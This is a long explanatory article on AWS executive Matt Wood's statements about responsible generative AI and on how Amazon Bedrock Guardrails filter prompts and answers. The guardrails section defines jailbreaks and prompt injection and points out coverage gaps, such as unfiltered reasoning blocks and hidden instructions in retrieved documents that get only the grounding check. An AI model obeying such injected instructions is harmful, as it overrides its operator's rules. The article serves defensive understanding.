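# Matt Wood on responsible generative AI and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, 2023–24

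## Who Matt Wood is and what Amazon Bedrock does

Matt Wood is the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's division that rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations. In 2023 and 2024, during an earlier period at the company, he was one of the vice presidents who explained its generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) to customers and reporters. Much of that work concerned Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets companies use AI models from several developers. From late 2023, Bedrock also offered guardrails, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs against rules the customer sets.

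### Career

Wood came to cloud computing from medicine and biology. AWS's current biography of him lists medical school at the University of Nottingham, a PhD in machine learning and a postdoctoral fellowship at Weill Cornell Medicine, where he worked on bioinformatics and on getting computers to handle ordinary written language. He joined AWS in 2010, according to CRN's *AWS AI VP And Longtime Innovator Says ‘Farewell To Amazon’*, and helped launch products such as SageMaker, which developers use to build and train machine learning models.

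According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Amazon's Rekognition service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photographs in a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union, and Wood responded by recommending a stricter confidence setting than the default. In January 2019, he called an academic audit of the same service "misleading" in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

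Sources differ on Wood's job titles. CRN, drawing on his LinkedIn profile, says he was a vice president from 2016, but he signed the 2019 reply as "general manager of artificial intelligence". GeekWire dates his appointment as vice president of AI to September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In late 2023, TechRadar's *A total game-changer* introduced him as "Vice President, Product", while other outlets at the same conference called him vice president of artificial intelligence. By July 2024, AWS was calling him vice president for AI products. The differences probably matter little, since the work CRN describes, helping customers and partners use AI, fits all of the later titles.

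Wood announced his departure from Amazon on LinkedIn in 2024, and a company spokesperson confirmed it to GeekWire. On 29 October, the accounting and consulting firm PwC (2024) announced that he had joined as its US and global commercial technology and innovation officer. In an announcement of PwC's expanded alliance with AWS, Wood praised Automated Reasoning checks, a newer Bedrock safeguard, as a way to "mitigate factual errors". Because PwC is an AWS partner, his praise should be read as a business partner's endorsement.

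Wood returned to AWS in May 2026, after 19 months at PwC. GeekWire, which saw the internal memo, reported that the post of chief AI and technology officer was new and that he would report to Julia White, the chief marketing officer, which it attributed to the role being customer-facing. In October 2026 he told Haranas, in *AWS AI Chief On Making AI ‘Cheap And Easy’* (2026), that AWS wants to make building an AI system as easy as building a website. On 3 December he gave the final keynote of re:Invent, the company's annual conference in Las Vegas, and urged developers to "embrace the prototype", as Mzekandaba reported in *AI is expanding ambition, says AWS tech chief* (2026). Three years earlier he had told TechRadar that AWS let companies use AI "not as a prototype, but in the center of the business".

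### Foundation models and Bedrock

Older machine learning systems mostly did one job each, such as sorting customer comments into pleased and angry or forecasting sales. A foundation model is far larger. Its developer trains it on enormous quantities of text or images, and it can then summarise, translate, write or answer questions without separate training for each task. Other companies adapt these models or build products on them. Few of those companies could afford to train their own from scratch, and Bedrock was meant to serve the ones that couldn't.

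AWS announced Bedrock in April 2023, in a post by Swami Sivasubramanian, then its vice president of data and machine learning. He wrote that customers wanted a simple way to find good models, did not want to run large clusters of machines, and wanted to adapt models with their own data without exposing that data. AWS met these needs with an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. A company's application sends text to Bedrock, a model running on AWS's machines produces a reply, and Bedrock returns it to the application. In principle, the company can switch models by changing the address of the request.

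According to Sivasubramanian, a customer could also adapt a model by pointing Bedrock to labelled examples, and as few as 20 might be enough. Bedrock then trains a separate copy of the model that only that customer can access, and leaves the original unchanged. This was an early form of the privacy promise that Wood later repeated on stage.

Bedrock's first models came from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Stability AI and Amazon itself, which offered its Titan family. By November 2023 Amazon had added models from Cohere and Meta and was telling customers that no single model suits every use, a position AWS calls model choice. At re:Invent that month, AWS chief executive Adam Selipsky used this argument against Microsoft, which relied heavily on OpenAI. OpenAI's board had just dismissed and reinstated its chief executive. GeekWire reported that Selipsky told the audience customers should avoid a cloud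 company "beholden primarily to one model provider".

AWS was not neutral either, since it sold its own models alongside the others and Amazon had recently agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Bedrock's range has nevertheless grown considerably since then, and it now includes OpenAI, the company Selipsky was warning about. In December 2026 AWS announced that Bedrock would offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, according to the Japanese trade outlet クラウド Watch (*AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表*, 2026).

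### Hallucination and retrieval

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, choosing words that are likely to follow the ones before. The resulting answer is often true, but this process doesn't guarantee it. Researchers call a fluent answer a hallucination if it is false or if the source it should rest on doesn't support it. Unsupported answers are as awkward for a company as false ones. If a chatbot describes a typical refund policy when the company's own policy differs, the company may have to honour or retract what the chatbot said.

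The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from passages retrieved from a document store. Amazon described how Bedrock does this in its November 2023 press release. The customer tells Bedrock where the documents are, and Bedrock fetches their text and saves it in a vector database. The database represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, so passages on similar subjects have similar lists. When a user asks a question, Bedrock finds the relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question. The model can then use information that wasn't in its training data, such as this week's price list or an internal manual.

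RAG makes unsupported answers less likely but doesn't rule them out. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024) includes a small demonstration with a bank's list of charges. The list included a late-payment charge for credit cards but no transaction charge. When asked for the transaction charge, the model gave a relevant but wrong answer, even though it had the correct document. The post attributes such errors to models that "conflate multiple pieces of information". Even a company with a good document store therefore has reason to check answers before customers see them.

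### Why a company would add its own filters

Most foundation models have some built-in protection because their developers train them to refuse requests for, say, violent or hateful material. Those refusals reflect what the developer considers harmful for everyone, but a business usually has narrower concerns.

Amazon's standard example is a bank that may want its online assistant to decline to give investment advice and to avoid questions about competitors. There is no reason for a general-purpose model to refuse either request. Asking which fund to buy is an ordinary question, and answering it becomes a problem only when the answer comes from a institution overseen by a financial regulator. Amazon's other example is the summary of a customer service call, from which the company may need to remove personally identifiable information (PII) such as names and email addresses. The summary is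 accurate, but it contains information the company should not keep.

Models do not always follow such rules when a company writes them into the model's instructions, and some users try to persuade models to break them. A separate filter does not depend on the model following its instructions. AWS placed its guardrails between the application and the model, where they check both the user's text and the model's response, according to its *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters*.

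Shared filters also make it easier to use more than one model. Each model has its own built-in refusals, so a customer that switches models or runs several at once gets different behaviour from each. Applying one set of filters to all of them gives the customer a single policy to write and maintain. AWS had an interest in saying so, since easier switching makes a service that offers many models more attractive, but the reasoning holds for any company that uses more than one model, whoever sells it the filters.

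### Launch dates

- **13 April 2023.** AWS announced Bedrock, at first in a limited preview.
- **28 November 2023.** AWS opened a preview of Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock. Customers could name topics that an application must refuse to discuss, and could set the strength of filters for hate, insults, sexual content and violence. AWS's *Safeguard generative AI applications with Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2023) limited the feature to English and to two US regions.
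- **23 April 2024.** Guardrails went on general release, with the same limits on language and region. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock is generally available* (2024) lists the additions: filters for misconduct and for attempts to trick the model, a list of blocked words, and the masking or blocking of PII.
- **10 July 2024.** At its New York Summit, a one-day customer conference, AWS added the contextual grounding check, which tests an answer against a source text, and an API that applies guardrails to models running outside Bedrock.

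### Who announced what

Selipsky, not Wood, launched the guardrails in the re:Invent keynote of 28 November 2023. "Today, we're announcing Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock," he said, according to the transcript that CRN printed in *AWS CEO’s 6 Boldest Re:Invent Remarks* (2023). He introduced the feature by referring to the voluntary commitments on safe AI that the company had made at the White House earlier that year.

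Wood appeared in the same keynote to demonstrate a different product, Amazon Q, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's own documents and software. SiliconANGLE's *AWS re:Invent up close* (2023) describes him showing how Q connects to services such as Salesforce and Slack and indexes what it finds there, and reports him saying that AWS does not train its underlying models on this material. Pagano, in *Highlights from Adam Selipsky's AWS re:Invent 2023 Keynote*, recalls another part of the demonstration, in which Q diagnosed faults in AWS services. In Pagano's account, Selipsky introduced Guardrails midway through the keynote and Wood demonstrated Q later.

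Wood gave his keynote at the New York Summit on 10 July 2024. Sivasubramanian had given the previous summer's (Constellation Research, *AWS launches generative AI tools for developers*, 2023). AWS (2024) described the theme of Wood's keynote as the use of data for "secure, responsible AI development", but guardrails were a modest part of it. AWS's description of the video lists ten launches, including the grounding check and the new guardrails API. The rest were mostly tools for programmers and additions to Amazon Q. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts from Matt Wood’s keynote at AWS Summit New York* (2024), an analyst's account, includes security among its five themes but does not mention guardrails.

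Wood's colleagues explained the details that day. Diya Wynn, the responsible AI lead at AWS, and Anubhav Mishra, the product manager for Guardrails, briefed SiliconANGLE before the event for its article *Amazon updates its commitment to responsible use of generative AI* (2024). Wynn also spoke to a reporter for Digiday's *Amazon adds tools for scaling generative AI applications*. That article places her remarks on the guardrails API close to Wood's remarks from the stage, so the two are easy to confuse. Wood spoke about the uneven knowledge of models trained on the public internet, while Wynn spoke of "an additional layer or level of safety".

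The same goes for the company's written account of the feature. Antje Barth, who works with outside developers, wrote the preview post, AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock helps implement safeguards customized to your use cases*. Esra Kayabali, a solutions architect, wrote the general release post, and the July 2024 post is signed "Abhishek". Wood has an author page on two AWS blogs. The one on the machine learning blog lists older posts on subjects such as SageMaker and Rekognition, and the one on the AWS News Blog lists only two, both about facial recognition. Neither page lists anything on guardrails or generative AI, so his views on them have to come from his talks and interviews.

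## What Wood said in public, and how analysts and reporters answered

In talks and interviews between June 2023 and July 2024, Wood made four claims that matter to a company considering Bedrock. He said that AWS was not responsible for the safety of models it hosts, that no single model suits every job, that customers' data stays private on AWS, and that regulated industries were adopting generative AI faster than most.

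### Responsibility for hosted models

In June 2023 AWS offered dozens of models through SageMaker JumpStart, a catalogue for developers, and a smaller selection on Bedrock. Many of the JumpStart models were open-source, so anyone could download and alter them. In *Amazon's vision*, an edited interview for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2023) asked Wood whether AWS might be responsible for the safety of such models.

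"No," Wood replied. He said it helped to think of the models as applied statistics, called them "just a statistical parlor trick" and compared them to a database. He said this view made more sense of "where the responsibility lies for their usage". He didn't say who was responsible, but the comparison suggests the customer is, since a company that sells database software doesn't usually answer for what its customers do with it. He added that AWS was taking part in policy discussions and would "see how it plays out".

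Wood used nearly the same phrase to VentureBeat in early July, shortly before he was due to speak at that outlet's conference. The reporter presented "a mathematical parlor trick" as a dismissal of fears that AI threatens humanity's existence. In the quoted sentence, Wood doesn't mention those fears and goes on to say that the technology will help people make better decisions, so the dismissal is at least partly the reporter's reading.

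"It's only statistics" is a weak argument about responsibility, because it describes how a model works but not who should answer for the harm it does. A lift is applied mechanics, and its maker is still responsible for the brakes. The database comparison is better but only partly holds, because a database returns records that the customer put in, while a foundation model returns text shaped by training that the customer didn't do and can't inspect. If a hospital's assistant recommends a dangerous dose, the hospital chose to use an assistant for that purpose, but it didn't teach the model about doses.

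AWS didn't train most of these models either, but it did choose them. When Albergotti asked whether AWS was curating the best models, Wood said "Indeed" and explained that AWS would promote the most capable and popular ones from JumpStart to Bedrock. A company that advertises its selection has some duty to check what it offers. Albergotti had asked about safety, but Wood's position is stronger on use. The customer knows who its users are and what they will do with an answer, while AWS mostly doesn't, partly because it promises not to look.

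AWS's contracts are largely consistent with Wood's position. The current documentation page *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and for the content they generate with it. The service terms, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, class other developers' models as "Third-Party Content". *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names AI21 Labs as the seller of its own models, under its own licence. AWS keeps some control through its responsible AI policy (AWS, 2025), which bars customers from using any of these models for intentional disinformation or unauthorised impersonation, and it can suspend customers who break its terms.

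Other AWS staff were less blunt than Wood. Wynn, the responsible AI lead, told AWS's own writers that responsibility doesn't fall on one organisation alone. Amazon also tells customers that it tests its products for accuracy, fairness, toxicity and privacy, which suggests that it considers their safety at least partly its own concern.

The EU's AI Act now puts legal duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under European Commission guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of models that pose systemic risks must assess and reduce those risks, which include threats to safety and fundamental rights and loss of control over the model. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that develops a model and puts it on the market is the provider even if it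 uploads the model to a repository that someone else hosts.

On that reading, Anthropic is the provider of its Claude models on Bedrock, and Amazon is the provider only of models it develops itself, such as Titan. The comparison with a repository is inexact, because AWS also runs the models and charges for their use. Still, the Act probably supports Wood's "No" on hosting. It doesn't support the inference that if AWS isn't responsible, the customer must be, because the heaviest duties fall on the developer.

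The models have also changed a good deal since 2023. Amazon (2026) says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, available on Bedrock since September, can work across applications and operate a program through its ordinary interface when no API is available. Bedrock also carries OpenAI models that look for exploitable flaws in software. JPMorgan Chase uses them to test its own systems by attacking them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). Only eligible customers can use these models, whereas suppliers don't normally vet customers for a database.

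### Model choice

Wood told Albergotti that there probably wouldn't be "one model to rule them all", and he repeated the phrase to VentureBeat a year later. He argued that models differ in speed, cost and the tasks they do well, so a company gets better results by matching the model to the job. Some customers were already splitting large tasks into smaller ones and sending each to a specialised model, which he called "a very fruitful way to build more complex systems".

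Wood criticized AWS's rivals most sharply when he spoke to a group of industry analysts in New York. According to Constellation Research's *AWS' Matt Wood on model choice, orchestration, Q and evaluating LLMs*, he said that other providers were "very married to a very small subset of models". He said their customers had to use a model like a Swiss Army knife, and that nobody would be happy with a builder who brought only that to fix a house.

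The Swiss Army knife comparison assumes what it is meant to show, that a general model does a specialised job worse than a specialised one. The knife's blades are worse than full-sized tools, but the same isn't necessarily true of a large general model, so buyers have to test it case by case. Some did find using several models worthwhile. Nhung Ho, vice president of AI at the financial software company Intuit, said in TechTarget's *AWS customers grapple with generative AI shortfalls* that Intuit used several models because they differed in speed, cost and accuracy.

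Analysts mostly accepted the reasoning but doubted that it set AWS apart. Doug Henschen, who attended the New York session with Constellation's reporter, observed that Google and even Microsoft were saying much the same, though Wood insisted that AWS would be "Switzerland". TheCUBE Research, a sister company of SiliconANGLE, also met Wood in New York, in the first week of April 2024. In SiliconANGLE's *AWS’ AI blueprint emphasizes optionality, trust and scalable industry solutions* (2024), it responded "We're not convinced" to the claim that rivals were tied to a few models. It argued that Microsoft gave OpenAI priority but had added other models, and that if customers came to value variety, AWS's rivals could cancel its advantage by signing more partners.

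TheCUBE also raised a less kind explanation, "if you can't fix it, feature it", meaning that AWS might be presenting its lack of a leading model as a strength. As a counterpoint, it noted that AWS has long sold partners' products that compete with its own. TheCUBE discloses that many of the companies it covers are sponsors or research clients, and that none of them has editorial control. If AWS is one of them, theCUBE's doubts deserve more weight.

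Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Wood at the AWS Summit in New York in summer 2023. In TheWrap's *Inside Amazon’s Low-Key Plan to Dominate AI*, Kantrowitz wrote that Amazon was pitching itself as more neutral than its peers, but he judged it "not entirely neutral" because of Titan. He also explained why AWS could be relaxed about which model won. AWS earns money from the computing and storage whichever model a customer uses, and Wood told him that a customer might train a model once a week or once a month but would then run it thousands of times a day. The conversation was also released as the Big Technology Podcast episode *Amazon Reveals Its AI Master Plan*, which turns to ethics in its second half. Wood returned to the show for *Amazon's Longterm AI Vision* (2024), where model choice was again a main subject.

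Wood was telling customers to choose freely among models, but the weak point in Bedrock's range was its lack of OpenAI's GPT models. TheCUBE's April 2024 analysis included a survey of more than 1,800 business accounts by Enterprise Technology Research (ETR), which tracks technology spending. ETR scores each supplier by subtracting the share of customers who are cutting back or leaving from the share who are starting or spending more. OpenAI scored highest, at nearly 80%. *AWS CEO Matt Garman sees huge business opportunity for Amazon* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the GPT models were available only through Microsoft's cloud until OpenAI and Microsoft revised their exclusive agreement in April 2026.

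AWS opened a limited preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock on 28 April 2026. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 followed in June, three versions of GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra on 8 September (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). More security models came on 1 December, when OpenAI (2026) said that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's, which suggests that many AWS customers had been waiting for them.

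AWS still uses Wood's phrase. In *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026), Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's relations with partner companies, repeated it and said Bedrock had more than a hundred models. The argument is better supported than it was in 2023, but there is less reason to consider Amazon neutral. It has invested $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Oreskovic, in addition to its stake in Anthropic.

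### Customer data

In his New York keynote of 10 July 2024, Wood described "a schism" in some customers' minds, meaning a belief that they had to give up some privacy to succeed with generative AI. He said they didn't have to on AWS, which didn't use data passing through its paid AI services to improve the underlying models, and added, "We don't have humans reviewing any of that information." An analyst who admired the keynote repeated these promises in SiliconANGLE without testing them. A month earlier Wood had gone further, telling VentureBeat "We can't see the data" and crediting protections that AWS had built into its hardware.

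The subject was sensitive for Amazon. GeekWire noted that the company had denied a report in late 2023 that its Amazon Q assistant leaked confidential data. At the New York session for analysts, Wood named Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as the main rival on privacy.

AWS's published terms supported what Wood said. An earlier version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated that only software checked for misuse, with "no human review of, or access to, user inputs or model outputs".

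AWS made an exception in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Bedrock customers could use these models only if they agreed to share their prompts and the models' answers with Anthropic. AWS told customers that Anthropic required this material to be kept for 30 days and made available for human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes AWS's warning that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Anthropic said it needed the data to catch new kinds of attack on its safeguards. Because that purpose is different from training, the exception broke Wood's second promise but not his first.

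Chris Farris of the security firm Securosis argued that companies had paid for Bedrock because it stood between them and the model developers. "Bedrock's neutrality was the product," he wrote. He also complained that AWS had not warned customers' security teams and had published the instructions for blocking the feature only after launch. InfoQ found similar alarm on Reddit. One German user called the rule a "deal breaker", and another asked whether a company handling health records would now need a separate contract with Anthropic. The posts are anonymous, but they describe a real legal problem for any company that has promised its own customers to keep their data within AWS.

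AWS withdrew both models three days later at Anthropic's request, because of a US export control order. It has since changed the rule as well. AWS's *Data retention* states that Bedrock does not share customers' content with model developers today. Where a developer insists on human review, AWS's own staff carry it out. The current terms differ by model:

| Models on Bedrock | What AWS keeps to check for abuse | Who may read it |
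|---|---|---|
| Earlier Claude models, such as Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI's models, except its open gpt-oss family | Material that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Nobody; the checks are automated |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Everything, for up to 30 days | AWS staff, if a classifier flags it |

Some large customers are exempt from any retention when using the Fable models until 31 December 2026. With any model, AWS may still store and review images that appear to show child sexual abuse.

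Wood's statement about human review therefore matched AWS's terms when he made it but no longer holds for every model. The promise about training has lasted better, and Amazon repeated it for GPT-6 Astra in September. Wood didn't foresee, or at least didn't mention, that model choice and privacy can conflict, because companies that sell their models through a service can attach conditions. A customer that wants nobody to read its prompts can set Bedrock to refuse any model that requires human review, but it then has fewer models available.

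### Regulated industries

Wood told Albergotti in June 2023 that he was seeing "a lot of interest" from banks, insurers and healthcare companies, which aren't known for adopting technology early. At re:Invent that year he told GeekWire that this had been one of the surprises of the previous 12 months, and he gave his fullest explanation of it. He said regulators had spent 20 or 30 years making these companies sort out data privacy, governance and quality, which a company needs to do before it can safely connect its own documents to a model. A bank that already knows where its records are and who may see them can start for "a very small incremental investment". He added that these companies hold huge amounts of text, such as clinical trial reports and market research, which language models are good at summarising.

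By 2024 Wood was making a stronger claim. He told the analysts in New York that regulated industries were "moving slightly faster than the average", and he repeated the point to VentureBeat in June. None of the published accounts gives a figure for it. In his July keynote he named the New York Stock Exchange, the insurer Sun Life and the drug companies Pfizer and Bayer as customers. This is evidence that such companies used AWS for AI, but not that they moved sooner than retailers or manufacturers.

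Survey evidence from that spring makes it hard to treat regulation simply as a head start, though it doesn't refute Wood. In March 2024 ETR questioned almost 1,400 people who make technology decisions for their organisations, and theCUBE published the results in its April analysis. Nearly 70% said they had put some form of generative AI into production. The 431 who hadn't most often said they were still evaluating it, but theCUBE thought "the real tell" was how many cited privacy, security, legal or compliance worries. TheCUBE gave no breakdown by industry, so banks and hospitals might still have been ahead of the average.

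Both can be true, because data rules mostly govern what goes into a model, while a regulated company also has to answer for what comes out. The customers TechTarget interviewed at re:Invent 2023 made a similar distinction. AlayaCare, a Canadian home care technology company, used Bedrock to condense weeks of caregivers' notes for the next person to visit a patient. Intuit had found no language model it could trust to calculate taxes, and instead used a system that always gives the same answer to the same question. Michael Rivers of Roche said the company's tools supported pathologists, who kept control of the final answer. Nearly all of Wood's own examples resembled AlayaCare's, so his claim is more believable for reading and summarising than for making decisions.

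VentureBeat's June 2024 article is a weak source here. VentureBeat repeated Wood's claim about speed without asking for evidence, called AWS's dominance of AI "all but inevitable", and advertised an AWS executive's appearance at its next event. The technology commentator Stephen Arnold, in ArnoldIT's *Can the Bezos Bulldozer Crush Temu, Shein, Regulators, and AI?* (2024), said the article read like something a small group at Amazon drafted and then "polished to PR perfection". He counted about 3,300 words on Amazon and 260 on Microsoft and Google.

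Arnold offered no proof that Amazon was involved in the article, and he was careless himself, complaining that it never mentions SageMaker when it does so several times. One of the article's tables marks AWS's content safety features as "N/A", although guardrails had been generally available for two months. Amazon's publicists are unlikely to have let that through. More likely, an admiring writer took Wood at his word.

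## How Bedrock's guardrails work, from Amazon's documentation

A Bedrock guardrail is a set of rules that a company saves once and then attaches to its requests. It must contain at least one filter and a message to show users when it blocks their text, though AWS supplies default messages. When Wood gave his New York keynote in July 2024, a company could choose among five safeguards: content filters, denied topics, word filters, PII redaction and the contextual grounding check. AWS has since added a sixth.

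### The path of a request

The application sends the user's prompt to Bedrock with the guardrail's identifier and version number. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock checks the prompt against all the chosen safeguards at once to reduce delay. If any of them blocks the prompt, the user gets the company's refusal message, and Bedrock discards the model's output and charges the company only for the check.

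If the prompt passes, the model writes an answer and Bedrock checks that as well. If the answer passes, Bedrock sends it to the application unchanged. Otherwise, Bedrock either replaces the whole answer with the refusal message or masks the personal details and sends the rest. Blocking an answer costs more than blocking a prompt, because the company pays for both checks and for the model's answer.

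By default, Bedrock's guardrails don't check the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions to the model. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, they also exclude "reasoning content blocks", the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. An application that displays this reasoning therefore shows users unfiltered text.

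### Content filters

AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines the five kinds of harmful material that content filters check for. Hate means attacking people because of an identity such as race or religion, and insults include mockery and bullying. The sexual category covers direct and indirect expressions of sexual interest. Violence means threatening or glorifying physical harm, so a plain account of an injury shouldn't count. Misconduct covers text that seeks or gives information about committing crimes or defrauding people, so a bank's warning to customers about how a common scam works may come close to meeting that definition.

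A sixth category, prompt attack, covers jailbreaks, which are meant to get the model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections, which add instructions meant to override the developer's.

A classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories, rates its confidence that the text belongs in each one as none, low, medium or high. One sentence can rate high for hate and low for insults. The company then picks a strength for each category, and can choose different strengths for prompts and answers. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the effect of each setting:

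| Filter strength | Confidence ratings it blocks | Confidence ratings it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | No filtering | All |
| Low | High | Medium, low, none |
| Medium | High, medium | Low, none |
| High | High, medium, low | None |

A low filter strength blocks only content that the classifier rates as harmful with high confidence, so the names are easy to misread. The ratings measure how sure the classifier is rather than how bad the text is, so the low setting could block an obvious but mild insult and let a veiled threat through.

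### Denied topics and word filters

Content filters use AWS's categories, but companies define their own denied topics. Each topic has a name, a definition in ordinary language and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. For a topic named "Investment Advice", AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* suggests samples such as "Should I invest in gold?" A guardrail can hold up to 30 topics.

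The definition has to describe a subject. AWS tells customers not to write instructions ("Block all contents associated to cryptocurrency") or exceptions. A bank, for example, can't define its topic as all financial advice except questions about its own savings accounts, so it has to find a definition narrow enough to leave those questions out. AWS's sample definition covers inquiries about the "management or allocation of funds", which might well include a customer's question about whether to move money from a current account to a savings account.

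Word filters are much simpler, blocking exact matches from a list of up to 10,000 entries, each no longer than three words, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. AWS also maintains a profanity list that customers can switch on. It recommends word filters for competitors' names, which denied topics aren't designed to catch. Because the match must be exact, a misspelt name gets through unless the company has listed the misspelling too.

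### PII redaction

A company can choose to block or mask personal information. Blocking rejects the whole prompt or answer, while masking replaces each personal detail with a label for its type, such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}, and keeps the rest. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists 31 built-in types, from addresses and passwords to US bank account numbers and UK National Insurance numbers.

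Companies can add their own types of sensitive information with regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. In its April 2024 release post, AWS wrote one for hotel booking numbers of eight characters, each a digit or a letter from A to F. When a model summarised a call from a customer cancelling a hotel room, the guardrail masked the booking number along with the caller's name and email address.

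The built-in types rely on a machine learning model that estimates from context what a piece of text is. For example, ten digits might be a phone number or an account number. AWS warns that single words and short phrases don't give the model enough context.

Masking also doesn't cover several places where personal information can appear. If a company logs its Bedrock requests, the log keeps the original prompt, including the details the guardrail masked. The filter doesn't check what a model passes to other software either. In AWS's example, a model sends a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, and the address goes into the file unmasked.

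### Contextual grounding checks

The grounding check requires a source text, the user's question and the model's answer. It scores the answer separately for grounding, meaning how well the source supports it, and for relevance to the question. The company sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99, and Bedrock blocks any answer that falls below either minimum.

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* illustrates the difference between grounding and relevance with a source that names the capitals of the UK and Japan. If a user asks for Japan's capital, the answer "London" gets a low grounding score. The answer that London is the capital of the UK is correct but gets a low relevance score.

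The grounding score measures whether a source supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. In *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*, Gupta (2024) gave a model Amazon's 2023 shareholder letter and asked what the company was doing in quantum computing. The model described Amazon Braket, the company's quantum computing service. The letter didn't mention quantum computing, so the answer scored 0.01 for grounding and the guardrail blocked it, even though Braket exists. Conversely, an answer copied accurately from an out-of-date price list would score well.

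When a company marks a passage as the source, AWS applies only the grounding check to it unless the company also requests the other safeguards. A retrieved document containing a hidden instruction to the model could therefore go undetected, so a company that uses outside documents should mark them for both kinds of check.

### A bank's help assistant

Suppose a bank sets up a guardrail for its website's assistant. The guardrail treats investment advice as a denied topic, masks US bank account numbers, and requires responses to score at least 0.80 for grounding and 0.50 for relevance. It checks grounding against the list of charges AWS used in its demonstration. The scores below are invented for illustration.

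The first customer asks, "Should I put my savings into shares?" The prompt matches the denied topic, so the customer gets a refusal message written by the bank, which is the same whichever model the bank uses.

The second customer writes, "Why did you charge me $10 on checking account 4417093826?" The guardrail replaces the account number with a label before the question reaches the model. The model can still explain that the account has a monthly fee of $10. It can't use the masked message to look up the account, so the bank's application would have to identify the customer another way, such as by login. If the customer had also asked about shares in the same message, the guardrail would have blocked the whole message under the denied topic.

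The third customer asks for the credit card transaction charge, which is missing from AWS's list, and the model again gives the late-payment charge, 23.99%. The answer is relevant but scores 0.65 for grounding, below the 0.80 threshold, so the guardrail blocks it and the customer sees the refusal message.

If the bank lowers the grounding threshold to 0.60, the third customer receives the wrong figure, because the same answer still scores 0.65 and now passes. The results for the first two customers stay the same, because their cases depend on other safeguards.

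A bank might still have a good reason to lower the threshold. Suppose another customer asks what a checking account costs per year, and the model multiplies the monthly fee by 12 and answers $120. The answer is correct, but the annual cost isn't on the list. In the original version of the check, which AWS now calls the Classic tier, even reasonable inferences lower the score. If this answer also scored 0.65, a threshold of 0.80 would block it and one of 0.60 would let it through, but no threshold could separate it from the wrong answer about the credit card.

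In *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024), AWS used thresholds of 0.85 for grounding and 0.50 for relevance in its demonstration, and advised financial companies that a high threshold may suit them. Its current documentation suggests starting with 0.7 for both in conversational uses of the newer Standard tier. The two tiers can score the same answer differently, so a score of 0.65 doesn't mean that an answer has a 65% chance of being right. A bank has to choose its threshold by testing it on its own questions and documents.

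### Models outside Bedrock

At first, the guardrail ran only when an application called a model through Bedrock. The ApplyGuardrail interface, which AWS launched on the day of Wood's keynote, lets an application submit text for checking without calling a Bedrock model to answer it. The application labels the text as user input or model output. The answer can come from a model on the company's own machines or from another supplier. In VentureBeat's *AWS makes Guardrails a standalone API as it updates Bedrock*, Vasi Philomin of AWS said "it could even be OpenAI's models", which Bedrock didn't offer at the time.

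According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), the API returns an empty list if the guardrail finds nothing. If the guardrail masks something, the API returns the text with labels in place of the masked parts, and if it blocks the text, the API returns the refusal message. For a grounding check, the application must also supply the source and the question.

When a request runs through Bedrock, AWS replaces a blocked answer before the application receives it. With ApplyGuardrail, the application already has the answer, so the company's programmers must make sure a blocked answer doesn't reach the user. But they can choose when to check, for example by screening a question before the application searches its documents.

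### Features added after Wood's 2024 talks

AWS released the sixth safeguard, Automated Reasoning checks, as a preview in December 2024. It tests an answer against a company's written rules. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* uses an airline's ticket policy as an example. The check rejected an answer telling a passenger that the airport could correct a misspelt name, because the policy required an email.

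The company uploads its document, and Bedrock turns it into variables and logical rules, which staff can edit. When a model answers a question, several language models independently translate the question and answer into those variables. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements are consistent, then checks the translation against the rules.

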